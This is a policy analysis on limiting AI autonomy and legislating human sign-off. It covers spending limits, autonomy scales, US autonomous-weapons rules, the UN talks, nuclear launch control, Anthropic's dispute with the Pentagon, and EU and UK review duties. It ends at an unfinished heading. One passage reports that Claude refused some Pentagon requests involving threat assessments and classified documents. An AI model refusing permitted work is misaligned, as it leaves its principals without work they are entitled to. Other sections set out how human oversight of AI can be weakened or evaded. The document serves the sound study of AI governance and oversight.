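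Value limits should also apply to the total cost of a commitment. A subscription at $400 a month is within the limit for a single order, but a one-year contract commits the company to $4,800. Limits on scope are simpler. An agent that can pay only approved office suppliers can't buy shares, whatever its budget.

### Scales of autonomy

Spending limits don't show how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If an agent handled insurance claims, an operator would direct the work and ask the agent for help with parts of it. A collaborator would share the work with the agent, and a consultant would answer its questions. The agent would ask an approver only about risky steps, such as refusing a claim. An observer would watch the agent refuse claims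 and could stop it in an emergency.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still work at a low level of autonomy. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. A statute could use the scale similarly, for example by capping claims agents at the approver level. But the scale doesn't measure the stakes. An agent at the higher observer level with $50 to spend may be less dangerous than one at the approver level that can move the company's reserves, if nobody has listed those transfers as risky.

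Sharma and Pursiainen match AI's autonomy to the task. In an electricity network, they would let AI balance the load within milliseconds, because people are too slow to do it. Predictive maintenance could run under human supervision, while restoring or reconfiguring service would need human approval beforehand. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits, since AI may fail in conditions its designers did not anticipate. A single system may need several of these arrangements at once, which is a good reason to set a ceiling for each function rather than for the whole system. The proposal draws on existing research and standards. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair human judgment in a crisis.

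### Whether a ceiling blocks better decisions

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a general ceiling. They rank systems by how much control passes from people to the program. At the lowest level, the program's output has no effect on what happens next. At higher levels, the program chooses which tools to use and which steps to take, and at the highest it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that risks to people grow with each transfer of control, because the user has fewer chances to catch an error, a security breach or an unsafe action. They recommend systems that keep some human control and can still provide many of the benefits.

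Autonomy plausibly adds risk, but this alone doesn't justify a ban, because a ceiling can block a faster or more accurate decision-maker. In an electricity network, for example, waiting for a person to decide could let a failure spread. The paper's ceiling is also based on how a system works, which is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A simple program with authority to refuse thousands of insurance claims may do more damage than an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer.

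The objection about accuracy is strongest against a full ban. In the earlier example, handlers wrongly refused 500 of 10,000 valid claims and an AI agent wrongly refused 300. Under a one-way rule, the agent would approve 9,700 and pass the other 300 to the handlers. If the handlers wrongly refused 5% of these, the same rate as before, only 15 families would have valid claims refused. The real figure would probably be higher, because claims the agent gets wrong may also be hard for people to judge, and handlers may defer to its output. But it could not exceed 300, since the handlers can only turn the agent's refusals into approvals. A one-way rule would therefore refuse no more valid claims than leaving everything to the AI, though the insurer would still pay any invalid claims that the agent approved.

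### Authority that grows or lapses

A ceiling set for today's AI systems may become too low as they improve. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 1120, argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history", according to his office. Future algorithms might, but SB 1120 has no procedure for lifting its ban if they do.

California's rules for self-driving cars are more flexible. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. It can also withdraw permission, as it did in October 2023, when it suspended the company Cruise's driverless permits after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco.

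A similar law for AI decisions would have to specify how long a record a system needs. If a system makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, a regulator can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 10,000 cases, the regulator would need about 30,000 cases without one. The regulator should choose the cases, because a company could otherwise pick easy ones. The record applies only to the version and setting that the regulator tested, so a major update should return the system to a lower level of authority.

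An expiry date protects against changes that nobody reports. Under the AI Act, certificates from independent assessors last at most four years for systems on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the provider can extend them only after a reassessment. But most providers of those systems assess themselves and need no certificate, and four years is a long time for a technology that changes within months.

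Expiry has an advantage over revocation because the deployer must act to keep its authority, while a regulator must notice a problem before revoking a permit. But if the authority lapses and nobody is available to take over, the people waiting for a decision will suffer. A law with expiry dates should therefore require the deployer to keep enough trained staff to do the work without the system.

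## Limits on AI in the use of force and nuclear weapons

Governments have negotiated limits on what machines may decide in war for longer than in any civilian field. In 1907, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when any ship touches them, unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The rule did not require a person to approve each explosion, but it limited how long a mine could operate without human control. Many proposals for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take the same approach.

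### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Under the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), weapons must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording has not changed since 2012 and is central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive's failure to define the phrase a missed opportunity.

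The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. People can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The phrase therefore does not require a human in the loop. The directive also has rules for weapons that an operator only supervises and for weapons that nobody supervises after activation, although a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

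The directive also sets more specific requirements. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before the military fields the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission or environment requires the weapon to go through approval again.

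Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

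The third exemption was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities or mines. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). A weapon that seeks out and attacks people without supervision would need the officials' approval, a legal review and successful tests, but no change in the law. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police. A defence secretary can rewrite it without a congressional vote, although a 2023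 statute requires the department to notify the defence committees of changes.

### Pressure to revise the directive

President Trump ordered a revision of the 2023 directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The 2023 text still appeared to be in force in early December. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. It gives little detail about what should change beyond respect for the chain of command and faster adoption of AI.

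A revision of the US military's targeting doctrine approved in April describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI does so under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the quoted passage, which is about the future.

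Congress has considered setting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate defence bill with fairly specific provisions and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass.

The department is preparing to buy more of these weapons, so if the senior review stays in place, the same few officials will have many more to assess. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the project on 30 September 2026 to prepare a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare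 Command*, reported further deadlines on 2 December.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract that the directive doesn't contain. While negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, it insisted on keeping safeguards against the use of its Claude models in autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose".

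Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not constrain lawful military action, and that a model with built-in restrictions might fail during an operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

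In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two lawsuits followed over designations under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against a critic, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, focuses on adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

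The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under it. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented; according to PJ Media, she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

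The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

The cases concern procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether the military may let AI choose targets. They do suggest that a supplier's terms are a weak limit on military use. Lin wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", and it can then buy from a company with fewer conditions. The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act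 against its policies. Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier to be able to veto their decisions during a battle. A statute would avoid that problem, because it would apply to every supplier and commanders would know the limit before they planned an operation.

### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more readily that people should control nuclear weapons, but little of what they have agreed is binding. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on an autonomous weapon that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects or engages targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The ban would have been binding,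 since federal officials may not spend money on something Congress has forbidden them to fund, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress passed a milder provision in December 2024, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" are needed to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It contains no prohibition, spending limit or penalty. An official who ignored it would have to explain that to Congress, but probably not to a court.

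At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment and doesn't legally bind either country. It also doesn't define human control or provide for inspections.

None of the three clearly covers AI that only advises. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors. A rule that reserves the launch order for a president would not require someone like Petrov to check the warning first, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to go on. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review did cover this step by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's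 decision, but that was only a policy, which a later administration can replace. A binding law should require human involvement in assessing the warning as well as in ordering the launch.

### The UN negotiations

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Countries there have worked from a draft known as the rolling text. Its 2025 versions covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks.

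The draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war, for example because their effects cannot be anticipated or controlled. The second would allow other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a broader ban that covers unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

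The wording on human control is in dispute. Campaigners have promoted "meaningful human control" since 2013, and British policy also uses the phrase, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The United States prefers "judgment", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no further influence.

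The experts' 2026 work led up to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, even though it is at war. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

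On 21 November, the countries agreed on a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus process, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They have enough support to do so, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and Russia joined neither earlier treaty.

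### Human control at machine speed

The central objection to human approval is that people are too slow. Suppose a warship detects 20 missiles at a distance of 25 kilometres, each flying at 900 metres per second. They will arrive in about 28 seconds. An officer who takes five seconds to approve each interception can approve only five in that time.

But she can decide earlier. Before entering dangerous waters, she can switch the defences to automatic, limit them to firing at fast objects heading for the ship, and set the mode to end after an hour. She doesn't approve individual shots, but she has decided what the system may attack, where and for how long. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons fits this case well.

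Limits set in advance still depend on the machine identifying its targets correctly. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, so a rule allowing it to fire only at missiles would not have saved the crew. The operators could have intervened, but they had very little time and had learned to trust the system.

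The size of the limits matters too. If a drone may attack vehicles within one square kilometre for 20 minutes, the commander can look at the area beforehand and still makes most of the judgment. If it may attack them within 100 square kilometres for six hours, the area multiplied by the time is 1,800 times larger, which gives a school bus far more opportunity to drive into view. The directive requires such limits to match the commander's intentions but sets no maximum, and a treaty that merely required "limits" would have the same weakness.

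Some conditions are also hard to specify in advance. A tank usually remains a lawful target, but a soldier stops being one when he drops his rifle and raises his hands. Relying on limits set in advance is therefore much easier to justify for missiles and vehicles than for people, which supports the Red Cross's distinction between them.

The argument from speed doesn't apply to every attack either. A planned strike on a building usually leaves time for a person to check the target, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Jamming may be a more serious problem than speed. An operator can't approve an attack after the enemy cuts the radio link, so armies have a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack alone. If the operator chose the target before losing contact, the directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous. A treaty could allow the drone to finish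 that attack but forbid it to look for a new target.

### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and test a factory for banned chemicals, but it is harder to verify that a drone needs human approval to fire. That may depend on a single software setting, so a drone that waits for approval during an inspection could attack without it after an update the next morning. States are also unlikely to show rivals the code, since it could reveal how to defeat the weapon. Watching the drone in battle doesn't help much, because an observer who sees it hit a truck can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

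Limits that depend on hardware are easier to check than limits that exist only in software, such as a limit on the kinds of target a drone may attack. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't search for targets all day, whatever its software.

States could also record every attack and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint. This would expose tampering, but it could not prove that the record was accurate when it was made, and a state could refuse to hand it over.

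Checking compliance is difficult even within one government. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. It asked officials about the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, which are separate from Directive 3000.09. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

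## Writing a duty of human sign-off

The US weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. A civilian law that requires only "human review" has the same defect, because an insurer could comply by having an employee click "approve" on a list of refusals. To prevent this, the law has to specify who reviews the decision, at what stage, with what information and time, and with what power to overrule the system. It should also specify what the reviewer records and what the affected person can demand.

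### The parts of the duty

The reviewer needs both the skill to judge the case and the freedom to disagree with the machine. A claims handler may have the skill to read a plumber's report, but she has little freedom to disagree if her bonus depends on how quickly she clears the queue. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and confidence that their employer would not penalise them for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

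The timing of sign-off matters more with AI agents than with older software. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that an agent can complete several steps and change an external system before a person reviews the result. A duty to review "the decision" is therefore too vague. The law should name the act that must wait for sign-off, such as sending the refusal letter or releasing the payment.

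Organisations can also attach the review to the wrong step. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a hospital that uses an algorithm to sort incoming patients by urgency. If nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, the hospital has made an automated decision. A doctor will presumably see every patient eventually, but by then it is too late to change how long the patient waited.

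A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can check little more than whether the summary is consistent. To review the flooded kitchen claim, she needs the family's photographs, the plumber's report and the policy, and time to read them. A general duty to allow enough time is probably better than a statutory minimum of, say, ten minutes, which would be too long for a claim on an expired policy and too short for one where the cause of damage is disputed.

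The power to overrule can mean changing one outcome or stopping the whole system. A handler who finds the same mistake in three refusals should be able to do both, or at least reach someone who can stop the system immediately.

In practice, records are often the weakest part of human sign-off. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible for reviewing decisions, but not whether that person reviewed any.

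### Four laws compared

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, explains that human review can have two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law can also require it. The EU's AI Act uses it only as a requirement, while the UK's rules, California's privacy regulations and the EU's GDPR use it in both ways. In the table, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data.

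| Part of the duty | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | California's privacy regulations | EU GDPR, Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | People with "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support | A person acting for the controller; no stated qualifications | A person who knows how to interpret the output | A person acting for the controller; no stated qualifications |
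| Stage | While the system is in use; before any action on a remote biometric match | "In the taking of the decision", or afterwards on request | Before the decision, or on appeal | Afterwards, on request |
| Information and time | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output; no minimum time | No list of information; no minimum time | The output and other relevant information; no minimum time | No list of information; no minimum time |
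| Power to overrule | Power to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stop the system | Not spelled out | Authority to make or change the decision | Not spelled out |
| Record | The system's logs, for at least six months | No specific record of the review | No record in the definition of human involvement | No specific record of the review |
| What the person can demand | Notice that the system makes or assists the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Notice, information and an opt-out, with exceptions | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision |

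The AI Act has the most detailed rules about the reviewer, but it rarely requires anyone to approve a decision. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. A bank could comply with these rules by having an employee watch a system that refuses loans by itself. The employee would then be a human on the loop. A legislature that wants a human in the loop has to require approval explicitly.

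The deployer then chooses the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the qualities in the table, but it also lets the deployer organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The bank can therefore decide how many refusals each employee watches. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without humans.

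Article 26 of the EU AI Act entitles people to know when a listed high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation in some cases. Neither article entitles them to human review, so anyone in the EU who wants a person to reconsider the outcome still has to rely on the GDPR.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a right to human intervention but leaves nearly every detail open. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities supply some of the details. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person submits. The ICO wrote in an earlier post that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures".

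California's definition, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, is the most demanding about what the reviewer does. A reviewer who signs without analysing the output doesn't meet it, however well trained she is. In many cases, the regulations also let a business avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This gives businesses a reason to provide human review after a decision, even if nobody reviewed it beforehand.

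### The UK's meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may generally make such decisions if it provides the four safeguards in the table. But if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

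The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. This makes the law easy to update as systems change, but a government could also use the power to accept weak review.

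For now, organisations have only draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO updated it for consultation on 31 March 2026 and says it will inform a statutory code of practice.

The open wording has already caused trouble in recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions. Thirty employers can't show how common the problem is across the economy. But some of them may have believed they complied, so a drafter should not rely on the word "meaningful"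 alone.

### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act requires human approval before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" the match.

If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, a guard can't turn him away until two people have confirmed the match. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

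How much a second reviewer helps depends on how "separately" the two people work. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second always copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Even reviewers who don't confer may make the same mistake when they look at the same blurred image beside the same 97% match score. A stricter rule would require hiding the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second. The Act doesn't require this, though Article 12 does require the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result.

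The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken match can do someone more harm at a border or a police station than at a stadium, so this exception removes the second reviewer in some of the cases where people most need one.

Police do need another kind of approval when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. A judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, must authorise the search in advance or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a suspect is exempt. If the request is refused, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The authorisation covers the search, not each match, but Article 26 separately forbids a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

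### When the EU duties begin

The AI Act's oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety assessments, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The original date for these products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, was a year earlier. The GDPR's right to human intervention still applies in the meantime.

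Product-related duties may also narrow. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must identify cases in which existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements, including Article 14. For AI in machinery, the requirements will come through the EU's machinery law instead.

The duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the system. For example, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can still sell it with the same design in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. There is no final deadline for private users, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

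This rewards companies that launch early and then avoid redesigning a product, even if a redesign would improve it. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, whose providers often replace the underlying model. But it isn't clear how much change ends it. Orrick describes the test as substantial modification, and the AI Act's original preamble treats the two expressions as equivalent. The Act defines a substantial modification partly by what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but many older systems will never have had one.

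The EU postponed the duties largely because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard on human oversight, logging and transparency. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation extended those guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The regulation set no date for that part, although under its preamble the Commission is to have support ready in time. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued its *Human oversight guideline*, which covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

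*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways a standard could test oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that a credit-scoring system has a stop button and a trained overseer, but not that the overseer ever notices a bad score. Requiring every small deployer to run experiments would be excessive, but a provider that sells one system to 50 banks could run them once and share the results. Each bank would still have to check that its own staff work under similar conditions.

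### Approval, interruption and review after a complaint

Human approval before a decision takes effect suits cases where mistakes would be hard to reverse or notice, if there is time for it. For example, if an insurer refuses to fund surgery, a successful appeal may come too late for the surgery to help.

A power to interrupt suits systems that act too fast for individual approval. It limits the damage from a fault but does not undo it. If a claims agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a minute and its supervisor notices after 15 minutes, 300 refusal letters have already gone out. The duty to stop the agent should therefore come with a duty to recheck what it did while it was faulty. The law must also specify how claims are handled after the agent stops, because leaving them in a queue that nobody is working on can harm the families who filed them.

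Review after a complaint is cheaper and can be enough for visible, correctable mistakes, but it helps only the people who complain. If one in five of those 300 families complains, 240 get no review. When a complaint exposes a fault that probably affected other people, the deployer should have to look for those people.

A legislature can also require a later review that nobody has to request. UK law enforcement bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for limited reasons, such as avoiding obstruction of an inquiry. According to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the relevant part of the UK's data protection statute, anyone judging whether that involvement was meaningful must consider how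 far the reconsideration relied on profiling. Such a review suits decisions that the affected person doesn't know about and so can't contest.

### A model clause

For refusals of household insurance claims, approval beforehand is the natural choice, since a family without a kitchen can suffer for months while it appeals. A short clause could read:

1. A refusal of a household claim has no effect until a person ("the reviewer") has examined the claim and approved the refusal.
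2. The reviewer must be competent to assess the claim and have authority to pay it. The insurer may not penalise a reviewer for disagreeing with an AI system.
3. The insurer must give the reviewer the policy, the claimant's evidence and the system's output, with enough time to examine them.
4. The reviewer must record the reasons for the refusal and the evidence that supports them. An AI system may not write these reasons. The insurer must keep them for six years, with a log of the documents the reviewer opened.
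5. The claimant may see the reasons, submit new evidence and obtain a fresh decision from a different reviewer.
6. If the insurer cannot prove that a review complied with paragraphs 1 to 4, the refusal has no effect, and the insurer must decide the claim again within ten working days.

The six years match the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England. Logs kept only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could be deleted before a dispute reaches a court.

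Suppose a reviewer approves 300 refusals in an hour without opening a file. Under a rule like Article 26, the insurer could still produce, as evidence of compliance, her training certificate and a job description that gives her authority. Her approvals would carry less weight under UK law. In 2019 the ICO took the view that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment. If these did, the families would be entitled to human intervention, but the refusals would stand until they asked for it.

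Under the model clause, all 300 refusals fail, because the log shows that she opened nothing and the insurer has the burden of proof. The insurer has to decide every claim again, which gives it a reason to notice her behaviour before anyone complains. A regulator would still need to inspect a sample of logs, since a family that receives a plausible letter may not suspect anything.

A more careful reviewer who wanted to cheat could open each file for a minute and write "damage not covered". Paragraph 4 makes this harder by also requiring the supporting evidence. It is difficult to write "The plumber dated the leak to March and the policy began in April" without reading the plumber's report. But she could copy that sentence from the system's output, and the insurer might never find out. Since written reasons can't prove that a reviewer paid attention, the insurer would also have to test its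 reviewers with claims that contain known errors.

The remedy in paragraph 6 works for insurance because an insurer can reopen a claim without taking anything from another customer. It would not suit hiring, where cancelling an unreviewed rejection could mean dismissing the person who got the job. A hiring law would do better to require compensation for the rejected applicant and human review of their application for the next vacancy.

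## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Requiring human sign-off prevents mistakes only if reviewers notice them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot oversee algorithms as the policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because a faulty algorithm seems acceptable when an official is supposed to be checking it. Governments have continued to adopt these policies despite such criticism, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

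Some of the older evidence was more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff used a program that scored reports of possible abuse or neglect, and a software fault made some scores wrong for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. But those staff had other information about each family and were judging a single number. Recent experiments test people who review the work of AI agents, which is harder to check.

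### Reviewing an agent's actions

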